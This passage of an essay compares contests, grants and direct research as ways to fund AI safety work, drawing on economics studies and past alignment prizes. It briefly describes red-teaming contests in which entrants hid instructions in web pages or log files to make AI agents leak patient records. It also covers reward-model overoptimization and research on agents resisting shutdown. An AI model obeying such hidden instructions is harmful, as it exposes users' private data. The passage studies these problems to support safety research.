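A contest can mislead its organisers even if nobody changes their behaviour to win. Suppose each entry's score is its true quality plus an error, either from luck or from a trick that inflates the score. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A hundred teams enter, and the highest score wins.

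The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.8. If the organisers could score quality without error, the winner's expected quality would be about 2.5.

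*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula and applies it to AI systems that keep the best-scoring of several proposed changes. If the test has no systematic bias, the winning score overstates true quality by (1 − h²)σκ, where h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected highest of as many standard normal draws as there are proposed changes. In the example, this is 0.5 × 1.41 × 2.5, or about 1.8.

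This objection to contests is weaker than it may appear, because the winner is overrated but still very good compared with the average entry, which has a quality of 0. With 1,000 entries instead of 100, the winning score rises to about 4.6 and the winner's expected quality to 2.3. The problem is more serious when tricks vary more than quality does. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the top-scoring entry of 100 scores about 5.6, but its expected quality is only 1.1.

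*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of Goodhart pressure as apparently the easiest to beat, because a statistician can discount high scores. In a contest, however, the same team still wins if every score is halved. Retesting the finalists on new hidden models would help correct for luck, but not for a trick that works on every model the organisers know how to build.

The calculation also assumes that very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that selecting for a high score does little harm when errors follow a bell curve. When extreme errors are more common, higher scores among the top candidates can go with lower quality. For example, if one team finds a bug in the scoring software that gives an empty file a perfect mark, its entry will beat every working detector. Attracting more teams makes it more likely that somebody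 will find the bug.

Errors worse than ordinary bell-curve noise do occur in AI training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers trained language models to score well with an imperfect automatic grader, then checked the results with a second grader that stood in for true quality. As training continued, true quality rose at first and then fell. Independent bell-curve errors can't produce this fall, because true quality would keep rising with the first grader's score, only more slowly. A contest team that spends six months tuning its entry against public practice models is doing something similar, although organisers can limit the damage by keeping the final test secret.

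### Researchers who cannot wait for a prize

Delaney notes that some people who could win a prize are too poor or too cautious to try for it. A grant solves this by paying them while they work. The Long Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, often offered new and unproven grantees about 70% of what they might earn in industry, according to a comment on the *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*.

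Under that rule, a programmer who could earn $200,000 a year in industry would receive $70,000 for a six-month grant. Spending those six months on a contest with a 5% chance of winning $500,000 would be worth $25,000 on average. The chance of winning would have to be 14% to match the grant, and even then the programmer would end up with nothing about six times out of seven.

Whether someone can afford to enter a contest depends on their savings as well as their odds of winning. A programmer with $20,000 in savings and living costs of $5,000 a month will run out of money after four months, however good their idea is. The contest is formally open to everyone, but it favours people who already have a salary, a stipend or wealth. This weakens the claim that contests find unknown talent, because the people grantmakers have overlooked often lack research funding.

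### Secrecy and repeated work

Contestants have good reason to hide their failed attempts from rivals. Grant recipients lose less by sharing theirs, and funders can make early sharing a condition of the grant.

Secrecy wastes more time and work when rivals think alike. Suppose exactly one of ten methods will work, and a team needs a month to test each. If ten teams divide the methods among themselves, they find the answer in the first month. If they work in secret and each tests the methods in a random order, the first success takes about 1.5 months on average. If they all test the methods in the same order, starting with the most obvious, it takes an average of 5.5 months, no faster than one team working alone. The ten teams will have done 55 months of work between them instead of ten.

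A manager in charge of all ten teams could assign each a different method, which is a strong argument for direct research. Grants prevent duplication less reliably, because academics also compete to publish first and may not share their work until they do. But a company doing direct research can prevent duplication among its own staff and still keep the results from everyone else.

Some repetition is useful, because one team may succeed with a method that another tried badly. Rivals in a contest can also cooperate if it helps them win. In the Netflix contest, for example, three teams merged and won the prize. But Netflix set a precise target and kept it fixed for years, which gave the teams time to find out whose methods were worth combining.

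### Tasks that go out of date

Safety researchers may not have that much time. Delaney points to sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. They were popular for a while and then became less popular. A prize for improving them could have become much less relevant within a year. Grantees and employees could switch to something else, but competition organisers can't easily change an announced task once teams have spent their own money on it.

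Competitions can stay relevant longer by specifying a result and leaving the method open. For example, the task of finding a hidden trigger would still make sense if researchers stopped using sparse autoencoders. But the models used in the test also become outdated. Marks expects auditing tests to need regular changes as the design and training of AI systems change, so a detector's success on this year's models may be weak evidence that it will work on next year's. Updating the test keeps it relevant but makes it harder to compare new results with old ones.

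### What happens when funders are patient

The best-known evidence that patient funding works comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chose people instead of projects, supported them for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, usually lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project. Scientists whose early work failed had trouble renewing them.

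HHMI chooses excellent scientists, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of its funding. The researchers compared about 70 people whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. They weighted the second group to resemble the first and examined how each scientist's output changed over time.

HHMI's support increased the number of papers its scientists published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% of papers by 96%. The scientists also had more failures. They published 35% more papers that were cited less, after adjusting for the papers' age, than their least cited work from before their appointment. They also moved into new topics more often. This pattern suggests that HHMI did more than pick people who were about to become famous, since rising stars would have no obvious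 reason to produce more failures.

However, the comparison group was not random, and HHMI gave its scientists money and prestige as well as time. The study also compares two kinds of advance funding, and it supports long, flexible funding over short funding tied to a project. Many AI safety grants are more like the NIH's. A one-year grant with a list of promised results could discourage risky work about as much as a contest with a one-year deadline. A prize payable in ten years would reward long-term success, as HHMI did, but would not support anyone through the early failures.

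### Letting applicants choose the question

Contests require the funder to choose the task, and the funder may choose badly. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened when the US Air Force gave up some of this control. In its programme for small businesses, the Air Force had traditionally asked for very specific technologies, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

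In both kinds of competition, firms submitted proposals and the winners received money to carry out the work. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the budget determined the score needed to win. Howell and colleagues could therefore compare firms just above and just below that cutoff, which should have been very similar before the award. Their main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an award from the programme.

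An open award raised a firm's chance of later getting a military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, which is 69% of the average rate. The researchers took such a contract as a sign that the military had adopted the firm's technology. An open award also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and of getting a patent by 8.9 points. Awards on the traditional, specific topics had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although they paid about $150,000 each, compared with $50,000 for the open ones.

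The traditional awards did seem to increase a firm's chance of winning more awards from the programme, though the evidence for this is weaker. Policymakers were already worried about firms that relied on such awards without selling anything to the military or anyone else.

Open competitions attracted different applicants, including more firms from places like Silicon Valley, and this difference might have explained the results. But among 507 firms that had applied for a specific topic before they applied to an open competition, an open award still raised the chance of an outside military contract by about 15 percentage points. The researchers also found that, among the traditional topics, awards on vaguer ones led to more patents.

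This is good evidence that a funder can miss useful ideas by specifying too much, although the size of the effects is uncertain. The results may not carry over fully to AI safety. Many open applicants were adapting a product they already hoped to sell commercially, and the military was a huge potential customer. Few alignment theorists have such a product or such a customer.

Not every grant leaves the choice of topic open, either. One call for technical safety proposals from Coefficient Giving put a star beside its favourite topics and a dagger beside topics it advised applicants to avoid. The Air Force results count against narrow grants like this as well as against contests, and they would favour retrospective prizes, which leave the choice of topic entirely to the researcher.

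### Grantmakers use proxies too

Supporters of contests can reply that grantmakers also rely on proxies. Grantmakers can't observe the quality of research that nobody has done, so they judge applicants by how well they write, where they have worked, and what trusted colleagues think. The AI Security Institute asked applicants to one of its funds for "clear pathways to impact" and for research that would not happen without the money. But a skilled writer can describe a convincing pathway for a weak project, and reviewers can't be sure whether the research would have happened without the grant.

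Even long-established funding systems have these problems. *NIH Peer Review*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, examined a system that spends about $30 billion a year and that other countries have long admired. They were concerned that the scientists it supported were getting older, and asked whether the research was innovative enough.

Grant reviewers may also give too much weight to reputation. The Alignment Project received applications from 42 countries, but its 60 winning projects came from only eight. The best proposals may have come from those eight countries, or the reviewers may have felt safer with institutions they knew. Unsuccessful grant applicants also do unpaid work, and unlike losing contest teams, they don't have a detector to publish afterward. If each of the project's roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants spent a week on a proposal, together they did about 14 years of unpaid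 work.

The selection calculation also applies to proposals, probably with larger errors, because a plan is harder to judge than a finished detector. If quality accounts for only a quarter of the variation in reviewers' scores, compared with half in the contest, the highest-scoring of 100 proposals would have an expected quality of about 1.25, against 1.8 for the contest winner. If the task is easy to score, a contest is probably better at picking the best team.

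A different advantage of grants is that the proxy stops mattering sooner. An applicant may spend a few weeks making a proposal attractive to reviewers but can then spend two years on whatever seems most useful, while a contestant has to think about the score until the deadline. This advantage shrinks if the grantee soon needs another grant and expects reviewers to count publications. Employees also have to please whoever decides on promotions. The reply is therefore strong against short grants with demanding renewals, but much weaker against long support of the kind HHMI gave.

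Grantmakers have more trouble learning from their mistakes. Someone who funds malaria prevention can check whether fewer people get malaria, but a funder of a theory of deceptive AI may never find out whether it reduced the risk of a disaster, and so may keep favouring polished proposals for years. A contest organiser might also fail to notice that they chose a poor task, but outsiders could at least inspect the task and criticise it.

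Supporters of grants have to assume that experts can recognise good research even when they can't write a scoring rule for it. Ngo believes that great researchers can do this, and considers it the core skill of a scientist. If so, there is a reason to doubt scored contests for this kind of work. But experts should also find it easier to judge a finished paper than a plan, which is a reason to consider paying for finished work and letting experts choose the winner, provided that the researchers have something to live on in the meantime.

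## Prizes decided by judges, and schemes that mix prizes with grants

A funder that wants to pay for results but can't score them can have judges choose the winners. Five AI safety schemes have done this since 2017 and paid out about $700,000.

### The AI Alignment Prize

From November 2017 to the end of 2018, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran four rounds of a prize for technical, philosophical and strategic ideas about alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded it. The organisers were so pleased with the first round's entries that they raised its total prize money from $5,000 to $15,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement*). Over the four rounds they made 17 awards totalling $60,000.

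The prize did lead to some good work. Scott Garrabrant won the first round with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a list of the ways a proxy can fail. He had left it about 20% written for months and said he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. He and David Manheim later turned it into a formal paper. Vanessa Kosoy, who won the third round with a research agenda based on learning theory, said that without the prize she would probably have written the essay much later or not at all.

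Other winners would have done the work anyway. The top prize in the second round went to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. A reader of Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* of the winners (2018) objected that the paper had already been in progress. Christiano replied that a rule against such papers would push every winner to pretend that the prize had made a difference. Christiano also wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, whatever prompted the work. That aim is sensible, but a grant could achieve it too.

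At least one winning idea spread to other researchers. Alexander Turner shared first place in the last round for a method that discourages AI agents from causing side effects by penalising them for changing their own ability to achieve other goals. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind tested this penalty alongside their own in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. Turner had won a smaller prize in the third round for an earlier approach, which he developed in perhaps five to ten hours a week alongside research on designing molecules.

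The four rounds received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to LessWrong, the forum that hosted the prize. The average payout per entry rose from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last while the number of entries fell by three quarters, so money was evidently not the main attraction. In the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* of the fourth-round winners, Slepnev said that the first rounds had benefited from novelty and that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. One entrant suspected that some beginners had given up after seeing how polished the winning entries were. Slepnev still thought the prize was a good use of money, and considered the time it took the organisers its main drawback.

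### A prize for surviving counterexamples

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, offered prizes for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI to report what it knows. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief steals the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but if people trained it on answers that looked right to someone watching the camera footage, it may have learned to answer that the diamond is safe. ARC wanted a training method that would make the AI give the true answer.

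The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already described a series of methods and, for each, a counterexample, or a situation in which the method would fail. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 to $50,000 if it dealt with every counterexample published so far. This rule left the judges less room for personal taste, because they had to come up with a new counterexample to an entry or admit that they had none. An entry could win without solving the problem, as long as the counterexamples that defeated it were new.

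The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. No prize exceeded $20,000.

Later researchers seem to have built more on the problem than on the winning answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), for example, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever a particular name appeared in the prompt. They then used fairly standard techniques to test whether the correct answer could still be read from the models' internal activity. ARC itself turned to the mathematical question of how to make reasonable estimates when a full proof is out of reach, which it called central to its approach. ARC's own staff wrote the problem statement, so if it influenced the field more than the entries did, much of the credit belongs to direct research.

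### Prizes for essays and proposals

In late 2022, the AI Alignment Awards asked entrants how to stop an AI from learning a goal that resembles the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The other question was how to design a capable AI that neither resists shutdown nor tries to cause it. The organisers offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry, according to *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*. They received 118 submissions and awarded seven main prizes, the largest of which was $16,000, according to Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023).

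That prize went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proved that under certain conditions a useful agent will tend to care whether someone presses its shutdown button, and then looked for a condition to drop. The proposed agent has no preference between a future in which it is shut down early and one in which it is shut down late, even if someone makes one of them slightly better. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to delay the shutdown. Thornley and colleagues later trained simple simulated agents on this principle in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). This advanced the winning idea, but it doesn't count as adoption by others, because Thornley helped do the work.

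The most widely used winning entry would probably have been produced without the contest. Ethan Perez and three colleagues won $6,000 for using language models to write tests of other language models' behaviour. They produced 154 sets of tests and found, for example, that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them. Researchers at Anthropic published this work in December 2022, about a month after the contest opened, so it must have been well under way when the contest began. Perez was an adviser to the contest, and the organisers divided the money among the other three.

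Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used a prize to look for flaws in its own thinking. In its AI Worldviews Contest, it asked entrants when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Judges were to reward considerations that changed their beliefs, according to the summary of the rules in EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six winning entries. The six shared $225,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*.

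One of the two first prizes went to economists who argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected transformative AI within 30 years. They posted their essay in January 2023, two months before the contest formally launched, though Open Philanthropy had announced plans for a contest the year before. The best test of such a contest would be whether the funder later changed its grants or forecasts. Schukraft did not name any grants or forecasts that had changed, and wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

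Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for an existential risk tournament that Open Philanthropy had not funded. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research, so the prize was about 1% of that amount.

### Rewarding work that already exists

The corrigibility prizes that Harms awarded in July and September 2026 are part of a scheme that also makes grants. Harms's *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 for the year, divided about equally between grants and retrospective prizes. Grants would get projects started, and prizes would reward those that turned out well. Harms plans to award at least another $60,000 in prizes in mid-December.

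Harms argued that prizes save researchers from writing an application and that public recognition draws attention to good ideas. Nobody can yet tell whether the prizes will lead to more research or whether others will use the winning work. The advantage of a retrospective prize over every other kind is that the judge can wait to see whether anyone uses a result before paying for it. Harms mostly rewards work from the current year, which leaves little time to see whether it is used, but hopes to consider earlier work if the fund continues.

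### Tasks that are easy to judge and hard to score

These prizes all needed experts to read the entries, but the MineRL BASALT contests, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, set tasks that ordinary people could judge. Entrants built AI agents to follow written instructions in the video game Minecraft, such as finding a cave, or building a beautiful waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it.

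Most AI agents of this kind learn from a reward function, a formula that scores how well they do. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a beautiful waterfall, so the organisers provided none. They supplied recordings of people doing the tasks and hoped that entrants would develop ways for agents to learn from human feedback, such as demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. To choose the winners, people watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and decided which had done better. A rating system similar to those used in chess turned these comparisons into a ranking.

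The organisers allowed any method, and entrants only partly did what the organisers had hoped. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks in Minecraft* describes the agent that won in 2021. It learned to move around by imitating human players, and to recognise objects such as caves from images that people had labelled. But the team wrote the overall plan by hand, with rules for when to stop exploring and start building. This worked well in the competition, but it would help little with a task that programmers couldn't break into steps themselves.

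In their retrospective on the 2021 contest, Rohin Shah and the other organisers reported that teams used many kinds of human feedback and that the three winning teams took very different approaches. They were disappointed that fewer teams entered than in a sister contest, where agents earned points for obtaining a diamond. This may be partly because teams can use a score to measure their progress every day without asking anyone to watch videos.

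Comparing entries also takes much longer as their number grows. With 20 entries there are 190 possible pairs, so comparing every pair once on each of four tasks takes 760 judgements, or about 63 hours at five minutes each. With 40 entries it takes 3,120 judgements and 260 hours. A rating system can work with fewer judgements, without comparing every pair, but the public dataset from the BASALT contests still contains more than 3,000 comparisons. Judges for these contests are fairly easy to find, since anyone who knows the game can do the judging, whereas judging a theory of corrigibility takes time from people who could be working on corrigibility themselves.

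### Whose judgement counts

Entrants can tailor their work to judges' opinions, just as they can to a numerical proxy. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms, who was choosing the fund's grants, worried that publishing so many detailed views made it easy for applicants to repeat them back, and became suspicious of those who cited Harms's work without seeming to understand it. A judge can notice this kind of flattery, which a scoring program cannot, but may also miss it or mistake a sincere admirer for a flatterer. One remedy is to reward disagreement. In the comments on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms said that some of the first prize money had gone to a critic of corrigibility.

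Harms also tested how stable one expert's judgement is. After reading each grant application, Harms asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess it independently using an early draft of the fund's written criteria. They disagreed about whether the application was promising in about a fifth of cases. Harms reconsidered these and usually adopted Claude's view, reversing the original judgement on about 13% of all applications. Claude isn't a reliable measure of the truth, and Harms pointed out that their overall agreement was unimpressive because both rejected most applicants. But an expert who reverses that many judgements after a second look could easily pick the wrong winner from a strong shortlist.

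A second look takes time that experts often don't have. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports that one judge withdrew because of timing problems and another managed to comment on only some of the winning entries. The AI Alignment Awards planned to have about ten students read the entries first and pass the best to senior judges. This saves expert time, but students may reject an unusual idea that an expert would have recognised as important.

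The senior judges of the AI Alignment Awards were Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, all from the small community that already worked on these problems. A machine-learning researcher who commented on the contest's launch respected them but warned that the panel would look very strange to outsiders, who might conclude that people with a lot of money and little expertise were rewarding their friends. In a quick search, the researcher had found only one first-author paper by any of the four at top machine-learning conferences. Another commenter feared that this impression could cancel out much of the contest's benefit, even if the judging was fair.

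The organisers answered that few people had thought seriously about either question, and that the contest wasn't aimed mainly at established machine-learning researchers. Langosco had led the first paper on one of the questions, and Soares had led a founding paper on the other. These points defend the judges' competence well, but they don't help a funder who wants to recruit outsiders. Such a funder could add a respected outsider to the panel and publish the judges' reasons, as the AI Alignment Awards did for the winning entries.

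### An award that nobody won

Judges can also decide that no entry deserves the prize. In December 2020 XPRIZE launched a $15 million contest for a substitute for chicken breast or fish fillet, with $7 million, $2 million and $1 million for the top three places. The judges included chefs, food scientists and business experts, according to The National (2024). They tested the finalists' products in Abu Dhabi in 2024 and awarded none of that $10 million.

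Four of the six finalists protested together, according to AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize*. They said they had met every pass-or-fail requirement, so under the rules the three highest scorers should have won. Kantha Shelke, one of the judges, said no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant replied that the public guidelines contained no minimum score.

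XPRIZE (2024) confirmed in an official statement that nobody won and that its juries have "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to declare a winner. It praised the teams for coming close but did not identify the requirement they missed. XPRIZE had kept the right to pay nobody, but the finalists seem to have had good reason to expect a winner. The full scorecards might settle who was right.

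Several companies had already left in 2023, after a rule change gave the main sponsor a 90-day right of first refusal over investments and licensing deals. One of the remaining contestants complained that teams had diverted resources to a product that was designed for the contest and wasn't ready to sell.

A jury's freedom to withhold a prize protects the funder from paying for poor work, but it makes the prize worth less to entrants. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of producing the best backdoor detector, and the prize is $500,000. Entering is worth $50,000 on average if the funder always pays the best team. If the team thinks there is a 40% chance that the jury will withhold the prize, entering is worth only $30,000. The funder can prevent much of this drop by publishing a minimum standard at the start and promising to pay any winner who meets it.

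### Combining prizes with grants and contracts

XPRIZE did pay teams $3 million during the contest. Its terms set aside $500,000 for up to 30 semifinalists and $2.5 million for up to ten finalists, so a finalist could expect at least $250,000. Contestants told AgFunderNews that their costs far exceeded these payments, but such payments can make a contest much less risky to enter.

Our foundation could do the same with its $500,000. If ten equally good finalists compete for the whole sum, each wins $50,000 on average but has a 90% chance of getting nothing. If the foundation instead gives each finalist $20,000 and offers a prize of $300,000, the average is still $50,000, but every finalist gets at least $20,000. However, someone must choose the finalists before the results are in, which brings back some of the work of grantmaking.

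Grants can also follow a small success. After the AI Alignment Prize ended, Slepnev concluded that beginners need gradual rewards more than a single chance at a large one, and suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. The Corrigibility Research Fund works partly this way. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, it received more than 100 applications for its first grants and made eight awards worth $132,000, many of them to people not yet established in AI safety. They can later win a prize if their work turns out well.

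A prize can also reward people who share partial results. One winner of an early ARC prize estimated that they would have been half as likely to have the winning idea if they hadn't read a comment by Scott Viteri. They proposed giving Viteri 25% of the money, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward. Under this rule, each contributor's share is the average amount they add across every possible order of contributions. If Viteri's comment comes first, it adds nothing by itself. If it comes second, it doubles the chance of the idea, which adds 50% of the final value. The average of 0% and 50% is 25%. The winner believed that ARC had followed the suggestion, according to a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Making this a rule would give entrants a reason to publish half-finished ideas, but it would depend on winners being honest about who had helped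 them.

The economists Yeon-Koo Che, Elisabetta Iossa and Patrick Rey studied a different mixture in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (2021). In their model, a buyer wants someone to come up with an idea and someone to carry it out. The buyer can't verify how hard the inventor worked and doesn't know each company's costs of carrying out the idea, though the company does. The buyer can reward the inventor with cash or with a better chance of winning the contract for the second stage.

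Suppose our foundation has found a good detector and now wants a company to turn it into reliable software. The inventor and a rival both bid for the work. Whoever wins will make some profit, because the foundation doesn't know their true costs. If the foundation treats the inventor's bid as $10,000 lower than it is, the inventor becomes more likely to earn that profit. The inventor wins despite having higher costs only when the difference is less than $10,000, so little is wasted. A cash prize would be an expense on top of the profit the winner makes anyway.

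Che, Iossa and Rey therefore conclude that the buyer should rely mainly on the contract. The buyer should favour the inventor if the idea is valuable enough and disadvantage them if it is not, which gives inventors a reason to aim high. The buyer should add a cash prize only if the idea is exceptionally valuable.

This supports following a contest with a contract when the goal is a detector, monitoring software or another tool that somebody has to build and maintain. It is less relevant to a proof or a theory of corrigibility, where there may be no second stage to contract for and cash is the obvious reward. For researchers, the nearest thing to a contract may be a grant to continue the work.

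## Whom contests bring in, and whether AI agents can replace them

A contest brings unknown talent into AI safety only if people enter, some winners are new to the field, and some of those newcomers keep working in it. Organisers usually publish the number of entrants but very little about whether winners were new to the field or stayed in it.

### How many people really enter

In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run on a good laptop. Security researchers call this work red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. OpenAI hoped to attract researchers, developers and hobbyists, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

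More than 5,900 people took part in the contest, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich. But OpenAI received only about 600 submissions, so even if three people had worked on each one, most participants would have submitted nothing.

Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report a similar drop in a ten-day contest that two security companies ran that September. Of the 504 people who signed up, 217 attempted a challenge. Nearly all of them completed the introductory task, but only about a third, roughly 74 people, solved the last one, so sign-ups are a poor measure of how much talent a contest has reached.

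Gray Swan's contests have drawn the most effort. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Entrants either wrote to the agents directly or hid instructions in material the agents would read, such as a web page or a log file.

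*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that a later contest, on hidden instructions, had 464 participants. It lasted two weeks instead of a month, so the lower number doesn't prove that people had lost interest. Gray Swan also ran about six contests of this kind between late 2025 and August 2026, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and some people may have skipped a round.

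But Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the number of people able and willing to do this work has fallen. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024. About 15,000 people belong to the contest's online chat group, and Fredrikson said the group would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep it going. The October 2026 relaunch therefore added practice challenges for beginners and training certificates, with prize money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

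### Who wins

OpenAI gave ten teams $50,000 each in the gpt-oss contest. One prize went to Holistic AI (2025), an AI governance company that entered with University College London. A researcher in an academic machine-learning group led another team that finished in the top 20. Durner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, describes a closing event where fifteen teams presented their work. Durner's favourite entry analysed the model's internal activity to explain why the attack had worked, which takes considerable technical skill.

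The winners whose backgrounds are easy to find were already working on AI. They may not be typical, because companies and universities announce the prizes they win and hobbyists often don't. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many of the ten teams were new to safety.

Gray Swan's winners are even harder to trace because many compete under pseudonyms. In the spring 2025 contest, 161 people won prizes, and the top ten took about $54,000 of the $171,800, according to Gray Swan (2025). The contest did pay some beginners, since some of the money was reserved for first-time entrants. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer in Melbourne. A grantmaker looking for security researchers would almost certainly have missed this person, but the lawyer, like Brunelleschi, is only one example.

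Better evidence about outsiders comes from industrial science. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 research problems that 26 companies posted on InnoCentive, a website that showed them to as many as 80,000 scientists. Most of the companies had already tried to solve the problems in their own laboratories, some for years. More than 12,000 scientists expressed interest, and Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed those who submitted solutions.

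Entrants were more likely to win the further they thought the problem was from their own field. Women were also more likely to win than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani interpret both results as evidence that people on the margins of a field think about its problems differently. In one case they cite, a physicist solved a company's chemical engineering problem by applying electromagnetism.

The study compares only people who chose to enter. A chemist might enter every chemistry contest, while a physicist probably enters only after spotting a possible solution. Physicists would then win more often even if they were generally worse at chemistry. This matters little to a funder who wants those physicists to come forward, but it makes the result weak evidence about which field to hire from. The entrants also rated their own distance from the problem, and some winners may have liked to think of themselves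 as outsiders. Because the companies' own experts had already failed, unusual approaches had an advantage they might not have on a new problem.

Outsiders can have a higher success rate than insiders and still lose most contests. If 10 outsiders and 90 insiders enter, and each outsider is twice as likely to win as each insider, an insider wins about 82% of the time.

Jeppesen and Lakhani limit their conclusion to problems with clear criteria for success and great uncertainty about how to achieve it. Finding backdoors is that kind of problem, so their study is a good reason to let anyone enter a contest to find them. But it can't show that the winners go on to a career in the field.

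### Whether newcomers stay

Nobody seems to have published a follow-up on what entrants to AI safety contests did next. In spring 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute offered the top ten contestants fast-tracked job interviews, but the announcement came too early to show whether anyone was hired. Gray Swan now also invites its best performers to test real systems for clients, so some hobbyists could end up doing this work professionally.

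OpenAI has made the strongest public claim about recruitment, but for a contest unrelated to safety. In Parameter Golf, entrants competed to train the best language model within strict limits on size and training time. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* calls the contest "a meaningful talent discovery surface" but gives no number of hires.

The missing figure matters a great deal to a funder that wants recruits. If the gpt-oss contest brought five people into safety research who would otherwise have done something else, its $500,000 in prizes cost $100,000 per recruit, which might be cheap even if the flaws contestants found were worthless. If it brought in nobody, the flaws alone have to justify the prizes. Gray Swan could learn a lot by asking its 161 prize winners, and the 161 people who came closest to winning, where they work now.

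### Getting people to enter

In a forum discussion of safety prizes, one commenter who wanted more experiments with them wrote that supporters underestimate the work of finding entrants. Organisers have to publicise the contest, pursue promising people, make it easy to take part, and give quick feedback. This takes away some of the contest's advantage over grants, because an organiser who spends weeks persuading particular researchers to enter is doing much of a grantmaker's job.

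The same commenter thought that a large prize matters less than people expect. In the commenter's opinion, Scott Alexander's book-review contest has been very good at finding talented writers, while Open Philanthropy's much better-paid contests for criticism and for new causes produced less impressive work. This is one person's impression, and the difference may partly reflect that more people can review a book than can find a new cause for a foundation. But the impression fits the AI Alignment Prize, where the number of entries fell even as the average payout rose.

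Money may do more good when it covers entrants' costs than when it funds prizes. The computing company Runpod contributed $1 million in computing to Parameter Golf, and OpenAI says this played a major role in opening the contest to more people. A prize of the same size would have gone to a few winners, after everyone had paid for their own experiments.

### Agents against human researchers

If solutions to a problem can be scored reliably, a funder may not need to find people to work on it. It could pay for AI agents to try hundreds of methods and keep whichever score best. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have tested this idea twice.

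In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. They chose this problem because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, the weak model judged which of two chat replies was better, and the strong model had to learn from those judgements, which were often wrong.

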